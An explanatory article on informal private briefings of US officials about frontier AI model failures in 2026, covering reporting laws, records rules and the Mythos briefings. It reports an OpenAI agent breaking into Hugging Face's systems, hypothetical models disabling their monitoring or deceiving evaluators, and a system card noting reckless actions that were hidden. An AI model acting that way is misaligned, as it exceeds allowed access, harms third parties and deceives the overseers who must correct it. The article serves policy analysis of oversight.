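# Informal private briefings of political officials about frontier model misbehavior

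## What counts as a private briefing

On July 23, 2026, a White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's top technology adviser, had been briefed on an OpenAI agent that had gone rogue (Rozen, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*, 2026). The agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a security test. The official added that Kratsios was monitoring the situation. Reuters did not report who briefed him, on what day, or in what detail.

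Private briefings are one way the US government learns about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The company that builds a model usually sees its failures first. It can publish what it has seen, share it with government testers, or call a White House adviser or a cabinet secretary. No law requires such calls and no public record describes them, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from unnamed people talking to reporters.

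### Four features

A private briefing is a spoken or unpublished account of a model that someone gives to an official voluntarily, not under a reporting duty. The phrase is not a legal term. Reporters tend to write that an official "was briefed" or that a company "raised concerns", but those words also cover many other things, so the definition needs more detail and has four parts.

No law or contract requires anyone to give the briefing. If a company stays silent, an official therefore cannot tell whether it had nothing to report or chose not to report something.

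Whoever gives a private briefing also chooses which official to brief. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described in June 2026 how Amazon had taken concerns about the safety of models made by Anthropic, another leading AI developer, to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department does not directly oversee AI testing. Under a reporting rule, the concerns would more likely have gone to the Commerce Department, where the government's model testers work. Because Amazon had not built the models, its call was a third-party warning, which is a private briefing by someone other than the developer.

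The person giving the briefing also chooses its content. A developer that has run a test five hundred times can describe the one alarming run or the average of all the runs. Both accounts would be true, and the official has no log to check them against.

Finally, a private briefing leaves no public record, so it can be hard to tell whether one took place. In the Kratsios case, the British broadcaster LBC carried a slightly different version of the statement, in which the subject of the briefing was "OpenAI's disclosure". OpenAI had made that disclosure publicly on July 21, two days before the Reuters story. Kratsios received a private briefing if someone at OpenAI told him unpublished details, but not if an aide summarized the company's public disclosure, which anyone could have read about. Both versions of the statement are consistent with either possibility.

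### Neighboring channels

Officials hear about AI models in several other ways, and the four features separate most of them from a private briefing.

| Channel | Duty to give it | Who picks the listener | Who picks the content | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private briefing | No | The teller | The teller | No |
| Formal report | Yes | A law or written agreement | A law or written agreement | Sometimes |
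| Test under an agreement with CAISI | Only what the company agreed to | The agreement | Largely the testers | Some reports, until mid-2026 |
| Classified briefing | Depends on the agency's orders | Clearance rules and the agency | The agency | No, but usually a secret one |
| Published system card | Varies by place and company | Nobody: anyone can read it | Largely the company | Yes |
| Lobbying | No | The lobbyist | The lobbyist | Partial: filings on clients, issues and spending |
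| Whistleblowing | Rarely | The employee | The employee | Depends on the channel |

A formal report contrasts most clearly with a private briefing. It has a set recipient, set content and a deadline, so a late or incomplete report is an identifiable breach. A system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks at release, differs mainly in who can read it. Outside researchers can check it, and rivals can quote it against the developer.

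CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the Commerce Department's AI testing center. Reports since October 2026 call it CAISSI, for Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name fits an order Trump signed in September, which requires federal departments to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and that it had only an acting director in early November. Under President Joe Biden, leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the center. A CAISI test therefore resembles a private briefing in that the company can decline to take part. It differs in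 that the testers handle the model themselves and can try things the company did not suggest. The public now sees less of the results because administration officials told the center to pause its public reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites a Wall Street Journal story with unnamed sources.

Officials usually receive classified briefings from intelligence agencies, under rules about who may listen and who may repeat what they heard. Those rules don't cover a company executive's phone call to an adviser unless the subject is already classified.

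Lobbying and whistleblowing fit the table less neatly. A lobbyist wants a decision, but can describe a model's failure and ask for a lighter rule in the same call. That call is both lobbying and a private briefing, because the definition depends only on whether the caller gave an account of a model. An engineer's secret call to a White House adviser also has all four features. However, people who give private briefings normally speak for an organization, while a whistleblower speaks without the employer's authority and often against its wishes.

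### What the briefing is about

News reports use words like "rogue" and "safety issues" for quite different problems. Three of them matter most.

Misbehavior is harmful or deceptive action that a model takes on its own, against the intent of its developer or user. The agent that broke into Hugging Face is an example. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that would cause serious harm if someone misused it, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The model may do exactly what it is told, so the concern is who gives it instructions. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, meaning the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests.

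An official who hears about misbehavior needs to know whether the developer is in control: whether the agent is still running, which outside systems it reached, whether their owners know, and whether the same training would produce the same conduct in the next model. The developer holds most of the remedies, because only the developer can halt the model everywhere or retrain it. The official can insist that it do so or find someone with the power to order it. Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, proposed creating such a power in July 2026. Their AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security step in during a "loss-of-control scenario". LBC's summary of the bill describes this as a risky action by a model that its developer did not intend. Read literally, that summary also covers a jailbroken model that attacks a company at a user's request. The narrower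 sense of misbehavior excludes this case because a person directed the attack.

News of a dangerous capability calls for a different response, much of it aimed at people who have had no involvement with the model. For example, Mueller (2026) reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* that advanced models had made banks more afraid of an outage that would stop them from sending money. A Treasury secretary who hears this can get banks to repair their systems and can argue about who should have access to the model in the meantime. Punishing the developer makes little sense if the developer found the capability, told the government and held the model back.

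A briefing about a jailbreak is closer to a bug report. The official should ask whether the developer has fixed it, how many people know the method, and what the safeguard was preventing. If the model can do little harm without the safeguard, the official may not need to act. If it can break into a bank, the jailbreak is as urgent as the capability. The case for keeping a briefing private, at least for a while, is strongest for jailbreaks, because publishing the method helps attackers until the developer releases a fix. That case is usually weaker for misbehavior, because an account of what an agent did on its own seldom shows anyone how to reproduce it, although it may expose a security hole in the victim's systems.

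The categories overlap in practice. OpenAI's agent misbehaved in a way that also showed it could hack, so an official would have had reason both to question OpenAI's controls and to warn other companies. But an official who can't tell which problem the caller means is likely to choose the wrong response. Axios wrote only that Amazon raised concerns about "Anthropic safety issues", which could refer to any of the three categories.

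### The officials who take the calls

A political official is someone the president can dismiss at will, such as a White House adviser or a cabinet secretary. The term excludes career evaluators and regulators, who normally stay when an administration changes. Five political offices recur in the reporting of 2026, and their holders differ greatly in what they can do with a warning.

The Commerce secretary has the most direct power over a model. Howard Lutnick's department houses CAISI and runs export controls, the rules on which goods and technology may go to foreigners. In June 2026 Lutnick signed a letter imposing these controls on Anthropic, and the company's Fable and Mythos models came down as a result, Axios reported. Later that month he decided that "appropriate safeguards are in place" and gave companies and agencies access to Mythos, according to *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to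 companies after block* (Zimmermann, 2026). Axios's sources said he had once been "on the outs" and that the Anthropic dispute restored his standing. By November he was in trouble again over his department's handling of restrictions on AI chips reaching China. Reuters reported that senior White House officials were discussing whether to push him out, according to *Nvidia scandal deals blow to Trump's tariff strategy* (Mollman, 2026). He was still Commerce secretary on November 23, when The Week published *Lutnick feels the heat over Nvidia scandal* (2026).

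Bessent, at the Treasury, has no comparable power over models. According to one of Axios's unnamed sources, he has the trust of banks and of companies that run critical infrastructure. He also has a role in foreign policy, having led talks with China on AI safety and national security. Trump said on September 25 that Bessent would stay at the Treasury and would not become his "AI czar", as The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury's Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026) reported. Bessent was still in the post in mid-November, when he publicly blamed Lutnick's department for delay in blacklisting a company at the center of the chip scandal, saying, in Mollman's account, that "Commerce has the pen".

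The White House chief of staff influences which people and problems reach the president. Susie Wiles, who held the job until November, did not usually deal with AI policy, but she was receptive to Bessent's worries about what Mythos could do to the financial sector and helped reopen contact with Anthropic, according to Axios. Stephen Miller succeeded her on November 6 (White House, *President Trump Names Stephen Miller as 33rd White House Chief of Staff*, 2026), so a company that had built a relationship with Wiles had to build a new one with him.

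The National Cyber Director advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates digital policy across the government, so the office is an obvious place to report a model that can hack. Sean Cairncross held the post from August 2025 and lost favor as he clashed with other officials over AI security, Geller reported in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (2026). One of them was Bessent. Axios's sources said Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. Miller reportedly pushed for his removal, saying he lacked the credentials, according to Matishak's *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (2026). Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, became acting director in November.

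Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which makes him the president's science adviser. He can advise and persuade, but the office gives him no authority to stop a model. He does answer to Congress in public. On July 22, the day before the Reuters story, lawmakers questioned him about research funding (Kovac, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, 2026). He was still director in early November, when Donovan disputed his views on science policy in *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?* (2026). His influence over model testing had meanwhile grown. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, says that Lutnick had invited him and Cairncross to co-manage CAISI about six months before October.

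Some influential people outside these five offices also left or changed roles. David Sacks, Trump's AI and crypto czar, stepped down in March after using up the 130 days his part-time post allowed, according to GovCIO Media. Sriram Krishnan, the other main architect of the administration's AI policy, announced in June that he would leave at the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, now leads a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials whose members report to the president and the chief of staff. This turnover matters because if a company told Cairncross or Wiles something about a model over the phone and nobody wrote it down, their successors may not know it.

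### Hard cases

Suppose a company's safety lead calls a career tester at CAISI, outside any testing agreement, to mention that a new model has been deceiving its evaluators. The call has all four features of a private briefing, but the tester is a career official rather than a political one, and may have the skill to ask for transcripts and the time to read them. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in the story that ABC News carried, that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. A call to a tester may therefore now reach a political official second-hand, even though the company did not choose to brief one.

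A written memo to an adviser also counts, as long as no law or agreement required it and nobody published it. A memo is easier to examine afterwards than a conversation, which the participants may remember differently, because an investigator who obtains it can compare it with the company's test results. A memo that satisfies a notice clause in an agreement is a formal report, even if its tone is informal.

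Remarks in passing are harder to classify. An executive may call the Commerce secretary about chip exports and mention that a model in testing escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. This counts as a private briefing because the definition has no minimum length. Such briefings are probably the hardest to trace, since a calendar entry for the call would list only chips. Some threshold is still needed to exclude vague, gloomy comments about AI, and a workable one is whether the listener learned enough to ask a specific follow-up question. For example, "Our new model disabled its own monitoring last week" would meet this threshold, but "We are seeing some scary things" would not.

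A company may also brief an official an hour before it publishes the same facts. The call counts as a private briefing because nothing is public yet, but the official mostly gains time, enough to prepare a statement, warn an agency, or tip off an investor. Anything the caller adds that the publication omits stays private after publication, and an outsider could find it only by comparing the published text with a record of the call.

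## What companies must report and officials must record

A company that briefs an official privately may also have a legal duty to report the same event to someone else. As of December 2026, California and the European Union impose such duties, and New York's starts on January 1, 2027. Congress has not enacted one. Federal law also requires officials to keep certain records. The requirements depend on the office, so the public could request notes of a phone call immediately from one official but not until 2034 from another.

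### The state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
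- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control.

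These thresholds leave out much of what companies tell officials in private. A dangerous capability that a developer finds in testing is not an incident, because nothing has happened yet. A jailbreak becomes reportable only when someone uses it to cause catastrophic harm. Misbehavior that injures no one is reportable only if it involves deceiving the developer. An agent that openly breaks into another company's servers and does a few million dollars of damage would probably fall outside all four categories. Axios' *Scoop* on the White House's unpublished framework for frontier models noted that the state laws do not cover what happened at Hugging Face.

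California requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. A capability that could contribute to a catastrophe should therefore appear in one of these summaries, though possibly months after the company mentioned it to a cabinet secretary.

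Developers must report incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours. The form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. An official could learn more from a ten-minute conversation, but the report commits the company to a written account of what happened.

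New York's RAISE Act copies most of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The definitions in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* match California's almost word for word, but the deadline is much shorter. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it did. Without the second trigger, a company could delay the deadline by leaving its investigation unfinished. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois may become the third state with such a law, since its lawmakers passed a bill in May on transparency in the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing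 the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Both states exempt the reports from their public records laws and plan to publish only anonymized totals each year, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. A formal report may therefore be no more visible to the public than a private briefing. But an office must review a formal report, and the attorney general can sue if one is late or missing. Either state may pass a report to the federal government, so a White House adviser could learn of an incident without a call from the company.

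The penalties for large developers are small. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. New York can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Smaller developers that train frontier models have the same duty to report incidents, but neither law fines them for ignoring it.

California's SB 53 forbids a developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models, and New York's law has the same rule. Neither law limits the rule to public statements, so it could plausibly cover a phone call to a presidential adviser, though it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A broader federal criminal law makes it punishable by up to five years in prison to knowingly lie to an executive-branch official about a material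 fact within the government's jurisdiction, even when not under oath. Neither the state rule nor the federal one requires a company to call officials, and both are hard to apply to a caller who gives a true but incomplete account.

### The European duty

The EU AI Act covers a wider range of incidents, with no 50-person or billion-dollar threshold. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A serious incident is one that leads directly or indirectly to a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

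The act itself does not define "undue delay". The Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies may sign as a way of showing compliance, sets deadlines that depend on the harm:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying its own weights out
- ten days for a death
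- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The period begins when the company learns that its model was involved or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The company must update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and file a final report within 60 days after that. Under the code, the report also covers the chain of events, the company's response and an analysis of the cause. An official would most want these facts after a private briefing, but neither American state's form covers all of them.

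| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | Serious incident; no mass-casualty threshold |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
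| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

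For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum European fine is $600 million. An American developer that sells its model in Europe might have to send EU regulators a detailed report about an event that it may describe to US officials however it likes, or not mention to them at all.

### The federal duty that lapsed

The US government also had a reporting requirement for about 15 months. In Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden directed the Commerce Department to require regular reports from companies developing very large models. The department was to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the weights from theft, and how the models did in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. Until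 federal guidance on testing existed, the test results were to cover topics including help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and the possibility that a model could replicate itself.

In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun compelling such reports. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make them quarterly, but never finalized it. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

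Biden's order required companies to report a model's capabilities before anyone was hurt, but it did not require a notice when a model misbehaved in use. The state laws do require such notices, though only for grave cases. If the order had still been in force in 2026, companies would have had to report to Commerce much of what they told officials about hacking capabilities, and any call to the Treasury would have been in addition to that report.

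### What Congress has proposed

No federal statute requires developers to report AI incidents. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By December, members of Congress had proposed several frontier AI bills, which differ in what they would require companies to tell the government.

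Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would have required incident reports, independent audits and continuing risk assessments, with duties that vary by the developer's size. The bill grew out of a June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that, unlike most of the state categories, the draft's definition of an incident did not require actual harm. That definition would have covered near misses, but the draft also dropped the category for models that deceive their developers, the only state category that covers misbehavior before anyone is hurt.

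Policy Gradients, a newsletter of the Foundation for American Innovation, explained that the July bill would also have overridden new state laws on incident reporting. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's revised version does not override stronger state laws and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

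Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he introduced on December 3, would require a company to get a license before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would verify the model's safety. The government would therefore receive most of the information before release, as evidence for the application. The need for approval would make it harder for a company to keep a known failure from officials, but the government would still depend on the verifiers to notice what the company left out.

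The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would go furthest. It would require incident reports and set civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It would also place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external use, so they would see some failures themselves. Hashim and colleagues' main criticism is that most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

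Two narrower bills each address one part of the problem. A House bill of June 25 would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). That bill comes closest to restoring the purpose of Biden's order. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The bill would also give Homeland Security a shutdown power, which it could use in time only if someone, most likely the developer, quickly told it that a model was out of control.

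The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any of these bills that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that six companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, have agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and meet further deadlines in January. Semafor called the agreement "nonbinding" in a passage that Political Wire quoted in *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). AiSeek's automated news summary, *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), described a stricter White House rule of October 9 that required all AI companies to report security incidents, but said the penalties were unclear. That summary is unconfirmed, so it is weak evidence that the rule exists,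 let alone that it is binding.

### What a conversation leaves behind

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency. The agency has 20 working days to decide whether to comply, though many requests take far longer. FOIA covers documents, emails and recordings that already exist, so an agency does not have to write down a conversation when someone later asks about it.

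A separate law, the Federal Records Act, requires agencies to document their policies, decisions and essential transactions. The National Archives' regulations extend this to substantive decisions and commitments that officials make orally. If a cabinet secretary promises over the phone not to restrict a model, someone in the department should write that down. If the secretary hears a warning about the model's behavior and does nothing, there may be no decision to document, so the rule is least effective for such calls.

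Even when a document exists, the agency may withhold it. FOIA's fourth exemption protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made the test for confidentiality easier to meet. Information now qualifies if the company customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy, though the Court left open whether the assurance is necessary. The company no longer has to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm. An executive who says "this stays between us" at the start of a call may help the company meet this test. The agency must also normally warn the company before releasing such material, and the company can sue to stop the release.

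In 2023, in a case about suppliers of execution drugs, the federal appeals court in Washington held that information must be commercial in itself to qualify for the exemption. It is not enough that releasing the information would hurt a business. Details of how a company trains or tests its model would probably qualify. The mere fact that a model lied to its engineers is less likely to, and the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the protected parts. No court appears to have applied this reasoning to an AI company's private account of a model's failure.

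FOIA does not cover the president's immediate personal staff or White House units whose only function is to advise and assist the president. In the leading case, *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1980), a journalist had requested notes and transcripts of Henry Kissinger's telephone conversations, made by his secretaries, from Kissinger's years as national security adviser. The Supreme Court ruled that these were not agency records because of this exclusion.

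Those papers come under the Presidential Records Act of 1978 instead. As written, the act makes them public property and requires the president to ensure that official activities, deliberations and decisions are adequately documented. The public cannot request them until five years after the president leaves office, and the president can restrict some categories, including trade secrets and confidential advice, for up to 12 years. Outsiders also cannot easily enforce the duty to document, because an appeals court ruled in 1991 that the act leaves judges almost no room to review a sitting president's record-keeping.

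The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires a charter, public notice, open meetings and minutes when the government sets up or uses a group that includes outsiders to get advice. It doesn't cover a phone call with one executive, because it applies only to groups. The implementing rules also exclude meetings where officials seek advice from each person individually or simply exchange facts. Companies could probably brief a task force together without triggering the act, because an appeals court held in 2005, in a case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, that outsiders who attend meetings do not become members unless they have a vote or a veto. The act could apply if company leaders gained a formal say in a White House body's decisions.

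The Lobbying Disclosure Act covers conversations but reveals little that is useful here. The quarterly filings list issues, spending and the agencies that lobbyists contacted, but not which official they spoke to, when, or what anyone said. A person counts as a lobbyist for a client only after making more than one lobbying contact and spending at least 20% of the time worked for that client on lobbying over three months. Most chief executives fall well short of that. A lobbying contact must also concern a law, policy, program or similar government action, so a purely factual account of a model's failure might not count, but it would if followed by a request to delay a rule.

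### One call to three offices

Suppose that on December 14, 2026, the chief executive of an AI company phones an official. The executive says that a model in testing has twice switched off its own monitoring, but that engineers have contained it and the company still plans to release it in February. The call lasts ten minutes. An assistant has entered it in the official's calendar, an aide types half a page of notes, and the company's lobbyist later emails a one-page summary. The company may also have to send California a report by the end of the month, depending on whether the model used deception and how much it raised the risk of catastrophe.

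If the executive called the White House chief of staff, all three documents are presidential records. Trump's term ends on January 20, 2029, so the public could first request them on January 20, 2034. Trump could keep the notes closed until January 2041 by restricting them as confidential advice, and could do the same with the summary by restricting it as a trade secret. A congressional committee could demand the documents sooner, but the White House could resist by claiming executive privilege, the president's right to keep some internal communications confidential.

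If the call went to Michael Kratsios at the Office of Science and Technology Policy, a reporter could file a FOIA request the next day. The office is part of the Executive Office of the President, but FOIA covers it because it does more than advise the president, as an appeals court found of its predecessor in 1971. The reporter would have a good chance of getting the calendar entry, with the executive's name and the time. The office could withhold much of the aide's notes under FOIA's fifth exemption, which protects internal deliberations, but it should release any facts it can separate from opinions. The company would ask the office to black out the summary, except perhaps the sentence about the monitoring. Kratsios could cause a further dispute by claiming he took the call as the president's personal adviser. Papers from that role would be presidential records, and the reporter would have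 to wait until 2034 to request them.

Scott Bessent's papers are the easiest of the three to obtain, because the Treasury is an ordinary agency and its secretary has no comparable White House role to invoke. The same exemptions apply, but Treasury officials would have trouble withholding his entire calendar. In 2006 an appeals court ruled that senior officials' calendars are agency records when staff rely on them to do business. Even if the entry read only "Call with CEO, 10 min," it would give a reporter or a committee a date and two people to question.

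The lobbying filing would hardly differ. If the lobbyist's email counted as a contact, the company's report for the quarter, due in late January, would list the White House, the science office or the Treasury, with a general description such as "AI policy". If only the chief executive had been in touch, the filing might not mention the office at all.

The differences between the offices also matter only if someone writes something down. Under any of these laws, officials who use a personal messaging account for government business must copy or forward the message to an official account within 20 days. In 2016 an appeals court held, in a case about an earlier head of the science office, that an agency cannot escape FOIA merely because its director keeps work emails in a private account. But neither rule creates a record of spoken conversations. If the executive calls the official's personal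 phone and nobody takes notes or sends a follow-up email, a request to any of the three offices will probably turn up nothing about what the official heard.

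## Briefings before a model is released

A briefing before release gives officials time to act while few people can use the model. If the model is good at hacking, agencies can fix their systems, warn banks and hospitals, and help decide who should get it first. Much of this is harder once anyone can buy access. The company also benefits, because officials who hear early are less likely to feel ambushed. An executive who is already talking to them can also influence what they do next. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported in the spring of 2026 that the leading AI companies were cooperating with the White House partly to avoid "more draconian steps".

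### The Mythos Preview briefings

The best-documented early warning concerned Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by March 29, 2026, Anthropic was privately telling senior officials that the unreleased model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. The column did not name the officials. Fortune had also obtained an unpublished Anthropic blog post that described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities.

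About a week before Anthropic announced Mythos, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with the heads of several AI and cybersecurity companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Vance and Bessent asked about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which cited CNBC. CNBC relied on two anonymous sources, according to Heise's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* reported that Vance had grown more concerned after a White House briefing on Mythos, but did not identify who gave it.

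Anthropic announced the model on April 7 and restricted it to just over 40 organizations, which would use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic limited access because Mythos had found bugs in every major operating system and web browser in tests and, unlike earlier models, could also write the code to exploit them. A company official told Axios that Anthropic had been briefing the Commerce Department, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian agencies and critical infrastructure, and "a broader array of actors". The official would not say whether the Pentagon was among them.

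Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) gives the fullest account of what officials heard. An Anthropic official said that before any external release the company had briefed senior officials across the government, including at CISA and CAISI, on the model's "full capabilities", including its offensive and defensive uses in cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that Anthropic had earlier agreed to give CAISI's parent agency access to major new models before release, so the CAISI briefing may not have been entirely voluntary.

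Officials acted on the warning. On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, called in the heads of the largest US banks and urged them to take the model seriously, according to Heise. Bloomberg reported that the government also asked banks to use Mythos to search for weaknesses. Anthropic had described the model to CISA's staff, but they could not test it. Two sources told Axios that CISA still had no access two weeks after the announcement, although other agencies were using the model.

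The warning also gave less lead time than Anthropic expected. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous capabilities, predicted in April that other companies would release comparable models in six to 18 months. By early May, Axios was reporting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos.

### Briefing a government while suing it

Anthropic gave these briefings during a legal fight with the Pentagon. The company had wanted assurances that the military would not use its models in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be able to use them in any way it considered lawful, and moved to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk. Trump wrote in February that the administration "will not do business with them again!" Anthropic challenged Hegseth's designation in two federal courts, and in March a judge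 blocked Trump's order that all agencies stop using its products. Boak and O'Brien (2026) give this history in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*.

The dispute made Mythos an awkward subject inside the government. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) called it a "hot potato" for Trump officials. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that in mid-April Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that the company had talked to the administration about Mythos and added that "we'll talk to them about the next models as well". Clark argued that the government "has to know about this stuff" because some of it affects national security. This is unusually good evidence that private briefings took place, since a named executive confirmed them on the record, but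 Clark did not say what the company told officials.

On April 17 Amodei met Bessent and Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff. Axios reported that they discussed the government's use of Mythos and Anthropic's wider plans. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the White House called the meeting "productive and constructive" and that the administration wanted wider access to the model. Even David Sacks, who suspected Anthropic of scaring people as a tactic, said on a podcast that the cyber warning was "more on the real side".

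Two months after the president had sworn off Anthropic, its chief executive was discussing future cooperation with the president's chief of staff. The briefings probably helped, but the officials also wanted the product. Despite the improved relations, the administration asked Anthropic to pause the expansion of access to Mythos, according to TheWrap, and in June the Commerce Department forced the company's newest models offline.

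### Cyber capability or misbehavior?

The briefings reportedly covered a dangerous capability, namely what a hacker or a defender could do with Mythos. An Anthropic official told Nextgov/FCW that they covered "what the model can do, where the risks are, and how we're managing them". Those risks could include misbehavior, but no published account says that Anthropic told officials about any before April 7.

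Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview includes tests of the model's hacking skills and a long assessment of its alignment, meaning how well its conduct matches what its developers intend. In a passage reproduced in the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the company wrote that the model had on rare occasions taken reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and that earlier versions had, in a few cases, apparently hidden that they had done so.

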